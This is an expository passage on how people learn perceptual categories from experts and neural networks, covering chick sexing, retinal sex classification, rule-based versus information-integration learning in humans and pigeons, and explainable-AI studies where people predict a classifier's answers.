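A hatchery would also have no use for someone who is right 90% of the time. In the 1960s, one hatchery paid sexers a cent for each correct bird and charged them 35 cents for each mistake. On a thousand chicks, a sexer with 89.8% accuracy would earn $8.98 and owe $35.70 in penalties, while one with 99.4% accuracy would make $7.84 after penalties.

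This helps explain why professionals spend so long learning rare types. They said they reached 95% accuracy in about two and a half months but took two to six years to reach their best, and several said they needed those years to learn all the types. One reported 45 types for each sex, and another had heard of more than a thousand. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that sexers identify the common types by the bead's shape but recognize many of the rare ones individually, from details that matter only for that type. The sheet doesn't include this knowledge of rare types.

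### Missing the same pictures

Accuracy alone can't show whether the instructed novices sorted the pictures as the professionals did. Suppose two people each label 13 of the 18 pictures correctly (72%). They agree on all 18 if they miss the same five, but on only eight if they have no mistakes in common.

Biederman and Shiffrar therefore calculated how often each group got each of the 18 pictures right, and correlated the novices' results with the professionals'. Before instruction, the correlation was 0.21. The novices had mostly taken a prominent bead as a sign of a male, so they did badly on males with small beads and on females with large concave ones. After instruction, the correlation was 0.82, because the novices now tended to miss the same pictures as the professionals.

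For two individual judges, researchers can use a related measure called error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues discuss in *Beyond accuracy* (2020). The formula is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of cases that both judges get right or both get wrong, and p_e is the share we would expect if they made their mistakes independently. For two people who each score 13 out of 18, p_e is (13/18)² + (5/18)², or about 0.60. If they share all five mistakes, κ is 1. If they share three, it is 0.45, and if they share none, it is −0.38. Mistakes are more informative than correct answers when both judges are good, since good judges will agree on most cases however they reach their answers. *LAION-C* (2025), which compares people with image classifiers on pictures unlike those used in training, gives values between 0.15 and 0.45, so people and classifiers still make quite different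 mistakes.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) explains that error consistency can't be high when one judge is much more accurate than the other. If one judge is 84% accurate and the other 72%, the maximum is about 0.66, even if the weaker judge also makes every mistake the better one makes. A correlation across pictures doesn't depend on overall accuracy, so it is better for comparing the instructed novices with the professionals.

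The novices' correlation of 0.82 with the five professionals is higher than the correlation of 0.57 between two random subgroups of the professionals. But those subgroups had only two and three people, so their averages are noisy. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the novices had become more like professionals than professionals are like each other. A standard correction for the noise suggests that even a perfect match would correlate at only about 0.85 with the five professionals' scores. The 0.82 is about as high as it could have been, although with 18 pictures its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.57 to 0.93.

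But people can find the same cases hard without using the same cue. In the two-cue example from the first section, Ann looks only at x while the model adds x and y. When the two cues match, cases near the middle are hard to judge by eye whether someone is judging x or the sum, so people using either rule will make mistakes on the same cases. A misleading photograph can have a similar effect if it hides several cues at once.

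The professionals can't have been judging the chick pictures by the bead's size alone. They never missed the two most common female types, one of which has the kind of large concave bead that fooled novices before instruction. To rule out other cues, an experimenter would need pictures in which the bead's shape suggests one sex and the rest of the anatomy suggests the other.

### Wholes and parts

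The professionals' own accounts don't make clear which cues they used. They said they looked for the bead, but also that they matched types. None remembered seeing simple diagrams like those on the sheet, because they had learned by sorting live birds and having experts check the results. Still, some described males as "round" and females as "pointy", so they could say more than the chicken-sexer in Brandom's example, who doesn't know how he or she recognizes a male.

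Other sexers report that they just see the answer. In *The art of chicken sexing* (2002), Richard Horsey compares them to bird-watchers, who can identify a distant bird by its "jizz", an overall impression that they can't break down into features. He argues that such skills feel holistic but rest on separate cues, which people can't detect by introspection.

Horsey's main evidence comes from reading. Most fluent readers feel they recognize whole words at a glance. In Van Orden's experiments, people read a question such as "Is it a flower?" and then saw a word. They often said yes to "rows", which sounds like "rose". This suggests they were turning letters into sounds without noticing.

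This is an argument by analogy, and reading is an unusually convenient case because an experimenter can change one letter at a time. Horsey has no similar experiment on chicks, but Biederman and Shiffrar's result supports the idea. If the professionals' skill couldn't be divided into parts, it would be surprising for a rule about one part to make novices' mistakes so similar to theirs. Horsey also describes some bird-watchers who saw a distant wader with a jizz that none of them recognized. When it landed nearby, it proved to be a very common species that had lost its tail. Their overall impression of that species had apparently depended on its tail, though they weren't aware of using it.

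According to Horsey, being told a cue is also not enough to acquire the expert's skill. Someone who has read that a wing patch distinguishes two similar birds will consciously look for the patch. Horsey suggests that instruction mainly directs attention to the right place, and that repeated exposure then lets people learn further cues there unconsciously. If this is right, a person could learn to look at the bead from either a minute with the sheet or 24 years in a hatchery, but would learn the further cues only from the years in the hatchery.

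### Learning from a network

Carlson could point to the part that mattered, but when the only expert is a neural network, researchers have to work out what it has learned before they can write a rule. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues tried this in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), using photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Neural networks can tell a man's retina from a woman's in these photographs, but ophthalmologists can't.

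Delavari and colleagues trained a network to tell sex from photographs of healthy eyes, then used two techniques to get ideas about what it had learned. One highlights the regions that contribute most to the network's answer. These were mainly the blood vessels and the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. The other gradually alters a photograph so that the network classifies it more strongly as male or female. The "male" versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a more prominent optic disc.

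From these pictures, the researchers wrote down 14 hypotheses, such as that men's vessels have more branches. They measured each feature in 100 new photographs, and nine of the 14 differed significantly between the sexes. They then tested those nine in another 400 photographs, and five of the differences replicated. The table shows each difference in standard deviations. It also shows how often someone would correctly pick the male eye from a male–female pair using only a perfect measurement of that feature, assuming the feature follows a bell curve in each sex.

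| Feature of male eyes | Effect size (d) | Correct choices from this feature alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More junctions in the vessels | 0.30 | 58% |
| More vessel branches | 0.27 | 58% |
| Darker ring around the optic disc | 0.24 | 57% |
| Greater total vessel length | 0.21 | 56% |
| More vessel coverage in one quadrant | 0.19 | 55% |

The second round of testing was worth doing because small samples often exaggerate the differences that researchers select for being large. In the first 100 photographs, the difference in branches had been 1.07 standard deviations, about four times as large as in the second round.

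Next, 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs looked at 100 male–female pairs and chose the male eye in each. After about 15 minutes of training, which combined a short illustrated presentation on the features with 50 practice pairs and feedback, they did another 100 pairs without feedback. The ophthalmologists did no better than the others in either test, improving from 51.6% to 65.9% while the others improved from 52.0% to 66.2%.

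The ophthalmologists' effect size was large, at 2.63, because it is their gain of 14 percentage points divided by the spread of scores between people, which was small. After training, their scores had a standard deviation of 4.0 points. Even if they all had the same ability, luck alone on 100 pairs would produce a standard deviation of up to about 4.7 points, so there is no sign that some had grasped the features while others had not.

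The network performed similarly. On two sets of held-out photographs, its area under the ROC curve (the measure from the pigeon study) was 0.66 and 0.73, equivalent to choosing the male eye in 66% and 73% of male-female pairs. Poplin and colleagues trained a much stronger network on about 1.8 million images, and it reached 0.97.

### What equal scores leave open

The similar scores are consistent with people having taken on all the knowledge drawn from the network, as Delavari and colleagues say, but also with people having learned something quite different. If a person and a network each choose correctly on 66% of pairs, they could make the same choice on every pair or on as few as 32%. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on 55%, slightly more than the 50% expected if both guessed at random. The study compared people's answers with the patients' actual sex, not with the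 network's answers, so it didn't measure label agreement.

Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, came closer to comparing individual photographs. Their network classified 82.9% of photographs correctly. They used it to find a different feature, the angle between two veins on the nose side of the optic disc, and taught this in an online quiz with 50 practice photographs. The 210 people who finished averaged 54% on 50 test photographs, and the best scored around 70%. Among photographs that people classified correctly, their confidence did not correlate significantly with the network's. This suggests that the photographs the network classified most confidently were not especially clear to people, though with accuracy this close to chance, any relationship would have been hard to detect.

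Ipek Oruc, who led the research by Delavari and colleagues, was more cautious in an article from the Djavad Mowafaghian Centre for Brain Health, saying that there must be further differences to discover because 66% is well short of 100%. The 0.97 reached by Poplin's network supports this, because it means the photographs contained much more information about sex than the trained observers were using.

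### A perfect follower of an incomplete rule

A learner may disagree with a model because the rule describes the model incorrectly or because the learner misapplied the rule. An invented example shows how to tell these two causes apart.

Suppose a network checks each eye for five signs. Each sign is present in half of all eyes, independently of the others, and the network classifies an eye as male if at least three are present. Researchers manage to describe only three of the signs, and they write the rule "male if at least two of these three signs are present".

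In a quarter of eyes, the three named signs are either all present or all absent, and the rule always matches the network. In the other three quarters, the named signs split two against one. The rule then fails only if both unnamed signs side with the minority, which happens a quarter of the time. Rule fidelity is therefore

1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 3/4 = 13/16, or about 81%.

Dora learns this rule and never misapplies it, so her label agreement with the network is also 81%. Eli learns the same rule but misapplies it to one eye in ten, at random. His agreement is 0.9 × 81.25% + 0.1 × 18.75%, which is 75%. Practice could raise Eli to 81%, but neither can do better than that without a better rule.

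Dora can state her rule and give a reason for every answer, but on the dependence view she understands only part of the network's concept, because the label also depends on signs her rule doesn't name. If we change only one of those signs in each eye, the network's answer changes whenever the other four signs are split two against two, which happens in 37.5% of eyes, but Dora's answer never changes. Practicing her own rule won't reveal the signs she is missing.

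The novices' 16% error rate in the chick study may come from flaws in the instruction sheet, from careless reading or from both. The study doesn't separate the two, because it doesn't report how many of the 18 pictures the sheet would classify correctly if followed exactly.

We can estimate how well the retina rule would work if applied perfectly, but only for predicting the patients' actual sex. If the five features were independent, someone who measured them exactly and gave each the ideal weight would choose correctly on about 65% of pairs. But junctions, branches and total length describe the same network of vessels, so they are surely correlated. Counting only the strongest of the three lowers the estimate to about 62%.

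People scored 66%, so they did at least as well as the features seem to allow. They may have judged the vessels better by eye than the software did, or picked up something else from the 50 practice pairs. No group received only the presentation or only the practice, so we can't tell from this study how much the stated features contributed. The estimate of what the features allow is rough because each effect size could be off by about 0.2 in either direction. Even so, it gives some reason to suspect people used more than the stated features.

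### Signs of sex and signs the network uses

A feature can also differ between men and women without affecting the network's decision. In an earlier version of the study, *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) argued that the network uses the differences they found, because the hypotheses came solely from the network. But they tested those hypotheses by measuring men's and women's eyes, and the measurements would have been the same if the network had ignored the features. In that version, the pictures that led to the hypotheses also came from a simpler network than the main classifier, because the simpler network's pictures were easier to interpret.

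Suppose a network classifies an eye as male if its vessels are rich and female if they are sparse. Suppose also that 90% of eyes with rich vessels have a dark ring around the optic disc, and 90% of eyes with sparse vessels have a light one. A learner taught to look for the ring will agree with the network on 90% of eyes. If the vessels differ between the sexes, the ring will also show a statistically significant difference in a large enough sample. But if we digitally darken the ring in every photograph, the learner will call every eye male, while the network's answers won't change. If half of the eyes have rich vessels, the learner and the network will then agree on only 50% of them all.

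Testing a network in this way requires changing the feature and watching the output. Dieck and colleagues moved a gray square across 120 photographs and recorded how the network's output changed. Covering the area around the optic disc strongly affected the output for about 80% of them. This shows that something there matters, but not whether it is the color, the edge or the angle of the vessels. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, a later study of patients with diabetes, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) acknowledged the same limit. Highlighted regions can show which parts of an image a network uses, but not definitively which features.

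In women with two X chromosomes, each cell switches one of them off at random, which might leave a visible pattern in the retina. Dieck and colleagues also tested whether the network relied on this pattern to recognize female eyes. People with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome and so can't have the pattern. The network still classified 33 of 36 photographs of their retinas as female, so the researchers rejected the hypothesis.

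Two networks trained for the same task may also rely on different features. Dieck and colleagues evened out color differences in the photographs before training their network. They think this is why they didn't find the color differences between male and female retinas that other researchers had reported. A network trained on such photographs probably has less opportunity to use a dark ring than one trained on the originals. A rule about the ring could therefore describe one network well and the other poorly, even if both label the same eyes "male".

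Building a classifier from features that people have already named can avoid some of this guesswork. *Interpretable Fundus Image Classification via Ring-Based Retinal Vasculature Features* (2026) describes a system that links its decisions to measurable properties such as the curvature and branching of vessels. The paper warns that these features are evidence for the model's decision, not diagnostic signs in their own right. A doctor who learned them would know more about the model but would still need separate evidence that they indicate disease.

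How useful a rule is also depends on the kind of difference it describes. Biederman and Shiffrar chose the contrast between a bump and a hollow partly because it looks the same from almost any angle. They point out that people recognize such contrasts easily but are slow and inaccurate at judging amounts, such as length or degree of curvature. All five of the retinal features are amounts. A novice with the chick sheet has to decide whether one bead is round, while someone comparing two retinas has to judge which has more vessel junctions. Even a perfect count would pick out the male eye only 58% of the time.

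## Categories that are hard to put into words: what transfer reveals

Some distinctions are harder to write into instructions than "round or flat", even when they depend on only two visible features. The sum x + y in the two-cue example was easy to state because both cues were numbers. Psychologists have also built categories from two features with no common unit. In the best-known experiment, people learned such a category but couldn't apply it to cases that looked different.

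### Two ways to divide the same discs

Experiments on these categories usually use discs filled with parallel bars. The width and angle of the bars vary from disc to disc, so each disc can be plotted as a point on a graph with one axis for width and one for angle.

In a rule-based category, a short rule about separate features decides the label. The rule may use one feature ("A if the bars lean right") or a conjunction of two ("A if the bars are wide and steep, otherwise B"). In an information-integration category, the label depends on how the two features compare, so a person has to combine them before deciding. In *Absence of cross-modality analogical transfer in perceptual categorization*, Edmunds, Inkster and colleagues (2020) put one such category into words by saying that a disc belongs to A if there are "more bars than the bars are upright". They add that this sounds nonsensical and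 that participants are unlikely to think of it.

Researchers can turn a one-feature category into an information-integration category by rotating the map 45 degrees. The distances between discs stay the same, so an ideal classifier would do equally well on both. The table shows each feature's average value, on a scale from 0 to 100, from *Testing analogical rule transfer in pigeons (Columba livia)* (Qadri, Ashby and colleagues, 2019). A higher bar score means more and narrower bars.

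| Category | First region: angle, bars | Second region: angle, bars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule-based A | 36, 23 | 36, 78 |
| Rule-based B | 64, 23 | 64, 78 |
| Information-integration A | 21, 40 | 60, 79 |
| Information-integration B | 40, 21 | 79, 60 |

In the rule-based version, an angle score of 50 separates the categories. At that score the bars are almost vertical, so the rule amounts to whether they lean right or left. In the other version, a disc belongs to A if its bar score is higher than its angle score. This rule is hard to describe only because people see bars rather than scores. Anyone could state it if the researchers printed both scores under each disc.

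### Two proposed learning systems

In 1998, Ashby, Alfonso-Reese, Turken and Waldron proposed that people learn these two kinds of category with different parts of the brain. In their theory, COVIS ("competition between verbal and implicit systems"), people use the verbal system to think of simple rules, hold them in working memory and test them. The implicit (or procedural) system gradually links regions of the map to responses as correct answers are rewarded. If no simple rule works well enough, the implicit system takes over.

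The theory makes several predictions:

- People should learn rule-based categories faster, because they can find the rule by testing a few hypotheses.
- Information-integration learning should depend more on getting feedback straight after each answer.
- People should be able to apply a rule anywhere on the map, but links between regions and responses should be useless outside the regions where they formed.

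The first prediction is correct for people when the rule uses one feature. Smith and Ell (2015), in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, also found that people learning a rule tend to improve suddenly, as if they had just discovered it. This fits the idea that people use a separate process to find rules, although the mathematical version of COVIS can't reproduce the sudden improvement.

The second prediction has less support. In a 2002 experiment, Ashby, Maddox and Bohil found that people learned an information-integration category better when they answered before seeing the label than when they saw the label first, while the order made little difference for a rule-based category. But the rule-based category depended on only one feature, and the information-integration category depended on two. Edmunds, Milton and Wills (2015), in *Feedback can be superior to observational training*, repeated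 the comparison using a conjunction as the rule, so that both categories required two features. Answering first helped about equally with both. The original difference may therefore have come from the number of features rather than from how easily people could describe the category.

### The same boundary in a new region

*Analogical transfer in perceptual categorization* (Casale, Roeder and Ashby, 2012) reports three experiments that tested the third prediction. People learned to sort discs from one region of the map, then sorted different-looking discs from another region divided by the same boundary. Transfer was nearly perfect for the rule-based categories, but there was no evidence of any transfer for the information-integration categories, even though people had learned them in the first region.

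In the third experiment, people got no feedback on the new discs. Feedback would have let them learn the second region from scratch. Qadri and colleagues report that accuracy hardly fell on the rule-based categories but collapsed on the others.

People in both groups would have done well on a test with held-out discs from the first region, and an experimenter might have wrongly concluded that both groups had learned the full boundary.

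The result shows that one group's knowledge was narrower, but it doesn't show that this group had learned without words. Suppose someone in the information-integration task ignores the bars and answers A whenever the angle score is below 31. With the categories in the table, this rule is right about 90% of the time in the first region, on both familiar and held-out discs. But nearly every disc in the second region has an angle score above 31, so the person would answer B almost every time and score about 50%. This rule is easy to state, yet it produces the same pattern that COVIS explains by a system without words.

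### Were people really combining the features?

Casale and colleagues had evidence against this alternative, because a standard analysis suggested that most people in their information-integration task had used the diagonal boundary. The analysis fits several boundaries to each person's answers: a vertical or horizontal line for a one-feature rule, two lines at right angles for a conjunction, and a slanted line for a combination of features. The boundary that best separates the person's As from their Bs, after a penalty for flexibility, counts as their strategy.

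Donkin, Newell and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying Strategy Use in Category Learning Tasks*, showed how much this analysis depends on which cases people judge and which rules the researchers consider. They taught 62 students to sort lines into four categories by length and angle. The best boundaries were diagonal, but a student could also do well with simple rules: short lines are A, long ones are C, steep ones are B and flat ones are D. These rules conflict for a line that is both short and steep, but the training set contained few such lines.

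After 400 training trials, the students judged 125 new lines from the corners and center of the map, mixed with familiar ones. They got no feedback on the new lines, which had no correct label. In the corners, students who combined length and angle should have changed their answers in an orderly way as the lines changed. Some students instead switched at random between the two categories that rules would allow, so they had probably been using rules.

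The researchers compared 27 possible models of each student's answers, including many rules that the standard analysis leaves out. They counted a strategy as clear only if its probability was above 90%.

| Strategy | Students | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clearly combined the features | 30 | 48% |
| Clearly used rules | 18 | 29% |
| Unclear | 14 | 23% |

The standard analysis would have put 89% of the students in the first row. Part of the drop to 48% comes from setting aside the unclear cases. If every student is assigned to the kind of model that fits better, 40 of the 62 (65%) combined the features. The result also depends on how heavily the analysis penalizes complicated models. With another common, milder penalty, the numbers almost reverse, with 34 students clearly using rules and 18 clearly combining features.

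On the training lines in the final block, students whose answers best fitted a combination averaged 79% accuracy, and those whose answers best fitted rules averaged 76%. The two groups had learned different concepts, but their accuracy was too similar to reveal this.

Nobody can be certain which strategy a real person used, so in *Due process in dual process*, Edmunds, Milton and Wills ran the standard analysis on simulated people to whom they had assigned strategies. In an information-integration task, the analysis wrongly classified more than a third of the simulated people who used a conjunction as combining the features. In a one-feature task, it classified nearly all of those who did combine the features as not combining them.

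### What the learners said

In the experiment on feedback by Edmunds, Milton and Wills, 80 people each sorted lines over 600 trials and then described their strategy in words or pictures. Of those in the rule-based task who reported a strategy, 45% correctly described the conjunction. Nobody in the information-integration task described the true boundary or anything like it.

Most of the information-integration learners (35) did give answers that the researchers could categorize, though. Fourteen said they had used only length or only angle, and 12 described a conjunction, such as "short, upright lines are A". The other nine mentioned both features, but too vaguely to tell how they had used them.

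According to the standard analysis, 12 of these 35 people had combined the features. Two of the 12 described a one-feature rule, six described a conjunction and four gave one of the vague answers. Edmunds and colleagues read all 12 reports as describing explicit rules. That seems right for the first eight, but the other four might have been trying to describe a combination.

These people may have used the rules they described, in which case the analysis misclassified them. Or they may have combined the features without realizing it and then offered a plausible rule when asked, much as the stocking shoppers gave sensible but irrelevant reasons. Edmunds and colleagues favor the first explanation. In related studies, people who sort by overall similarity can say so. The diagonal boundary also beat its competitors by much smaller margins than the rules did, which suggests that some people ended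 up in that group because nothing else fitted them well.

Neither this experiment nor Donkin's can settle the question alone. Donkin and colleagues tested new lines that could distinguish the strategies but collected no verbal reports, while Edmunds and colleagues collected reports but didn't test lines from untrained regions. A study with both could check whether learners follow their stated rules on lines where those rules and the diagonal give different labels.

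### From pictures to sounds

Casale's new discs were still striped, but Edmunds, Inkster and colleagues attempted a much larger change, from sight to hearing. Some of their 117 participants, all psychology students, learned to sort pictures of a box with a line inside. The line varied in length and in height within the box. These students then sorted tones without feedback. The tones had the same structure as the pictures, with duration in place of length and pitch in place of height. Other students sorted the tones without having seen the pictures.

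The researchers used a conjunction for the rule-based category, so that both tasks again required two features. Training on the pictures didn't improve how people sorted the tones, whichever kind of category they had learned. The data favored "no effect of training" over "some effect" by about four to one.

Many students sorted the tones consistently but with A and B swapped, so the researchers scored how far each person's accuracy was from 50% in either direction. Even when students got credit for the right division with the wrong labels, there was no benefit from training. Trained students also seemed unable to tell which label went with which tones, although "short" and "high" had each had a definite meaning a few minutes earlier.

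The students' reports suggest that some of them carried over the form of their rule. Of the students who had learned the conjunction, 80% described a conjunction for the pictures and 40% described one for the tones. None of the untrained students in the matching group did so, and 83% of them used a single feature. But to use "short and high" on tones, a person has to decide how short a tone must be to count as short, which they can't learn from the pictures. Edmunds and colleagues suspect that people need feedback to set these limits.

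The experiment also left little room for training to improve scores. Someone who sorted the tones by duration alone, or by pitch alone, could reach 75% without any training, and most of the untrained students used such a strategy. A category in which one-feature rules score 50% would be a better test.

So a rule that people can state doesn't automatically transfer. People who had learned a grammar in one set of letters also did worse when the letters changed. Casale's rule-based learners had a much easier task, because "leaning right" means the same thing for narrow bars as for wide ones.

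### Pigeons in the same test

If rule-based categories transfer because people can put the rule into words, pigeons shouldn't show the same difference. Qadri and colleagues trained eight pigeons to sort striped discs, four on rule-based categories and four on information-integration categories. The birds had to reach 80% accuracy in five sessions. One bird in the rule-based group never did. The other three took an average of 31 sessions and the information-integration birds took 28, so there was no sign that the rule was easier to learn. The review *Categorization* describes an earlier experiment, with eight birds on each kind of category, that also found no difference in learning speed.

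The researchers then mixed in 72 discs from the other region of the map and rewarded every answer to these, right or wrong.

| Training | Accuracy of each bird on discs from the new region |
| --- | --- |
| Rule-based | 64%, 64%, 81% |
| Information-integration | 32%, 42%, 46%, 47% |

All three birds trained on a rule-based category were above chance, and the best did about as well as it had on familiar discs. None of the birds trained on the other kind of category showed any transfer, and one was significantly below chance. The birds did worse than people, who transfer rule-based categories almost perfectly, but rule-based categories transferred better for both. Animals without language can therefore transfer a rule-based category to a new region, at least partly.

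The table of disc values suggests how they could do this without a rule. Suppose a bird learns to link each angle and each bar width separately to a button. In the rule-based version, the new discs have new bar widths but the same angles as before. The old links from angle to button still work, as long as the unfamiliar bars don't distract the bird.

In the information-integration version, both features take new values. The average new A disc has an angle score of 60, and the closest familiar value, 40, belonged to B. The average new B disc has a bar score of 60, and the closest familiar value, also 40, belonged to A. A bird relying on separate links would tend to put the new discs in the wrong category, which would explain why one bird was right only 32% of the time.

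Qadri and colleagues reached a similar explanation by fitting mathematical models to the birds' answers. A model with separate links for each feature accounted for the transfer in both groups and, in simulations, learned the two kinds of category at almost the same speed, as real pigeons do. The best-fitting model varied from bird to bird, so the evidence for this mechanism is not conclusive. But Qadri (2017), in *Testing Analogical Transfer in Pigeons (Columba livia) and Humans (Homo sapiens)*, had already suggested that the structure of the task can produce this kind of transfer whether or not the learner uses rules.

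In a second, harder experiment, Qadri and colleagues varied the feature that decides the label, using discs from ten small areas of the map, some of them far from the boundary. A learner who follows "leaning right or left" should find the extreme cases easiest. One rule-based bird, which had learned to sort by bar width, did best on the extreme discs and got 86% right overall. The other two, which had learned to sort by angle, scored 65% and 69% and seemed to do better near the boundary, where the discs were more like those they had trained on.

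This is some evidence that these two birds had no general rule. Angles are an awkward feature for the test, though, because bars that lean very far to the right or to the left are both nearly horizontal, so the most extreme discs in the two categories start to look alike. A later study, *Pigeons exhibit flexibility but not rule formation in dimensional learning, stimulus generalization* (2020), also concludes that pigeons don't form rules in tasks of this kind.

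The four information-integration birds all scored above chance in the second experiment, between 61% and 68%, without having learned the diagonal. Their answers didn't follow it, but enough of the ten areas happened to lie where their own way of sorting gave the right label. A score on new kinds of cases can therefore mislead in the same way as a score on held-out cases, unless the experimenter also checks which cases the learner gets right.

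People may still use a rule where pigeons use links. Unlike pigeons, people learn the rule-based version faster than the other version, and their transfer is much closer to perfect. But even people who start with a rule may stop relying on it. In two experiments on long practice, with about 633,000 sorting trials in total, Kovacs and Ashby (2022) found that people apparently came to sort automatically by linking similar-looking cases to a movement, not by using a verbal rule. A practiced learner could therefore give a correct rule from memory while sorting in some other way.

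On the reasons view, transfer can't replace a verbal report, because a learner with no words can achieve it. Transfer counts for more on the dependence view, since a bird that keeps responding to the angle of the bars when they become narrower is treating their width as irrelevant.

### When a learner should not extend the category

Transfer can distinguish between learners who match the model's labels equally well in one region. If the model's boundary continues into the second region, the knowledge of the learner with the angle cut-off of 31 is too narrow, and more practice in the first region is unlikely to reveal this.

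Narrow knowledge may come partly from how people are taught. Kattner, Cox and Green (2016), in *Transfer in Rule-Based Category Learning Depends on the Training Task*, taught people four categories. Some practiced telling particular pairs apart, which they could do with a rule that worked only for that pair. Others had to identify which of the four categories each case belonged to, so they couldn't rely on such a rule. The type of training affected how well people could then tell apart a pair they had never directly compared.

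The order of examples can also affect what people learn. *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences* describes an experiment by Goldwater and colleagues in which people could sort pictures either by color pattern or by a spatial relation between the parts. People who tended to look for rules found the relation when most examples of a category came one after another, but learned the color pattern when the categories alternated more often. People who tended to remember individual examples learned the color pattern in either order. If both orders led to equally accurate sorting, a machine teacher that chose examples only to raise label agreement would not favor either one.

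But a learner who doesn't extend a category isn't always making a mistake. Casale and colleagues could call an answer in the second region wrong because they had decided that the boundary continued there in a straight line, which the training discs didn't show. A chick sexer who refuses to apply the bead rule to another species hasn't misunderstood the rule, and may understand it better than someone who applies it without hesitation.

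Researchers can check where a trained model's boundary goes by running the model on the new cases. Suppose a network learns from wide-barred discs to label right-leaning bars A and left-leaning bars B. The researchers then give it narrow-barred discs, and it labels all of them B. Fay has learned the rule about leaning and applies it confidently to the narrow bars. If half of the bars lean each way, she agrees with the network on 50% of them. By Casale's standard, her transfer is perfect. Gus has learned the same rule, but says he has never seen discs like these and doesn't know how the network would label them.

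If the experimenter insists on an answer, Gus will guess and score about 50%, as Fay does, so the scores won't show that he has recognized the limit of what he learned and she hasn't. A transfer test should therefore compare learners' answers with the model's actual labels in the new region, and should let them answer "I don't know".

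## Predicting an image classifier's answers, including its mistakes

People's agreement with a model's actual labels is harder to interpret when they already know what the pictures show. Most adults can tell a dog from a cat, whereas striped discs have only the labels the experimenter gives them. Someone who knows the true labels will agree with a 95% accurate classifier 95% of the time, even if they know nothing about the classifier.

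This is a serious problem in explainable AI, the field that tries to make models' decisions understandable to people. Many of its researchers judge an explanation by how well it helps people predict the model's answers to new inputs. This test resembles Muggleton's definition of comprehensibility, but his students could read the program, whereas people in explainable AI studies usually have to predict the answers of an opaque network.

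### Naming the animal

Suppose a network is meant to tell huskies from wolves but answers "wolf" whenever the picture contains snow and "husky" otherwise. If 95% of the wolves stand on snow and 95% of the huskies on grass, the network is 95% accurate. Hana predicts its answers by naming the animal, while Ivan has worked out that it responds to snow.

| Test pictures | Hana's agreement with the network | Ivan's agreement with the network |
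| --- | --- | --- |
| An ordinary sample | 95% | 100% |
| Half of the network's answers are wrong | 50% | 100% |
| All of the network's answers are wrong | 0% | 100% |

In an ordinary sample of 20 pictures, Hana and Ivan differ on only one picture on average, and about 36% of such samples contain none of the network's mistakes.

If the experimenter tests Hana only on the network's mistakes, she can score 100% by realizing that every answer is wrong and naming the other animal each time. When half of the answers are wrong, the true label doesn't help her predict the network's answer. The experimenter also has to balance the mistakes within each category. If the network got every husky right and every wolf wrong, it would always answer "husky", and anyone who noticed this would score 100%.

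Another solution is to use pictures whose true labels people don't know. People then can't rely on what they knew beforehand, but they can still learn about the categories during the experiment. If the network is accurate, any real difference between the categories will help people predict its answers, even if the network relies on a different one.

### Huskies, leaves and foxes

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) used both solutions in a large online study. Taken literally, the title means that prediction is necessary for understanding. Using prediction to measure understanding also assumes that people who can predict the model understand it.

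About 240 people took part in each of three tasks. They studied five pictures with the network's answers, then predicted its answers to seven new pictures, and did this three times. Some people saw only the pictures and answers. Others also saw heatmaps, made by one of six methods, which color the parts of a picture that most influenced the network. The test pictures had no heatmaps, so people couldn't get the network's answer from the explanation. They could look back at the five pictures they had just studied, so the test depended less on memory.

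The researchers divided accuracy with explanations by accuracy without them to get a "utility" score, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped. The table gives the best of the six methods for each task, with accuracy averaged over the three sessions.

| Task | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with the best heatmaps | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Husky or wolf | 62% | 82% | 1.34 |
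| Two families of leaves | 75% | 85% | 1.13 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 60% | 60% | 1.00 |

In the husky task, the network had learned to use the background, and half of its answers in the experiment were wrong, so someone who named the animals would have predicted half of its answers correctly. Three of the six heatmap methods significantly improved predictions. A control group saw maps of the parts of each picture that tend to catch the eye, which had nothing to do with the network. They did slightly worse than people with no maps, so the improvement didn't come from seeing a colorful map.

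For the leaf task, the researchers chose two plant families that people couldn't tell apart by leaf shape and assumed that participants wouldn't know them. Three methods helped here too, but some of the improvement may have come from learning about the plants rather than the model. A heatmap that draws attention to the veins could help someone notice a real difference between the families, whether or not the network uses that difference.

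The best method also changed with the task. Grad-CAM, which highlights broad areas, did best on huskies, where the background mattered. Saliency, which marks individual pixels, was among the worst on huskies but the best on leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that each method suits features of a certain size.

None of the methods helped with the foxes, which came from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Half of the network's answers were wrong here too. The researchers first checked whether the heatmaps were unfaithful, highlighting pixels the network didn't rely on. Faithfulness didn't explain the failure, and in the two tasks where heatmaps helped, some of the most faithful methods were among the least useful.

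They found that the visual similarity of the highlighted regions in the two categories was a better predictor. A heatmap shows people where to look but not which feature matters there. For example, it might show that the network uses a fox's ears, but not whether it responds to their width or their pointed tips. In the husky task, people could see the difference between snow and grass as soon as they knew where to look.

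This explanation is plausible, but it rests largely on comparing three tasks that also differed in other ways. The network's mistakes on foxes may follow no pattern that anyone could learn from 15 pictures. One test would be to tell people in words which ear shape matters. If their predictions still didn't improve, the missing "what" wouldn't be the only problem.

Learners' own expectations can also lower their scores. *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* (Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch, 2017) proposed measuring the interpretability of a network's teaching examples partly by how well people learn from them. In one experiment, each concept consisted of lines close to either of two lengths, and people saw two example lines chosen by the network. They learned the full concept 18% of the time, compared with 8% after random examples. Many seem to have assumed that lines of intermediate length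 belonged too. On concepts such as "red", people classified 76% of new pictures correctly, compared with 71% after random examples. A low score on this measure may therefore reflect a learner's wrong assumption as much as a bad example.

### Predicting the answer to an altered input

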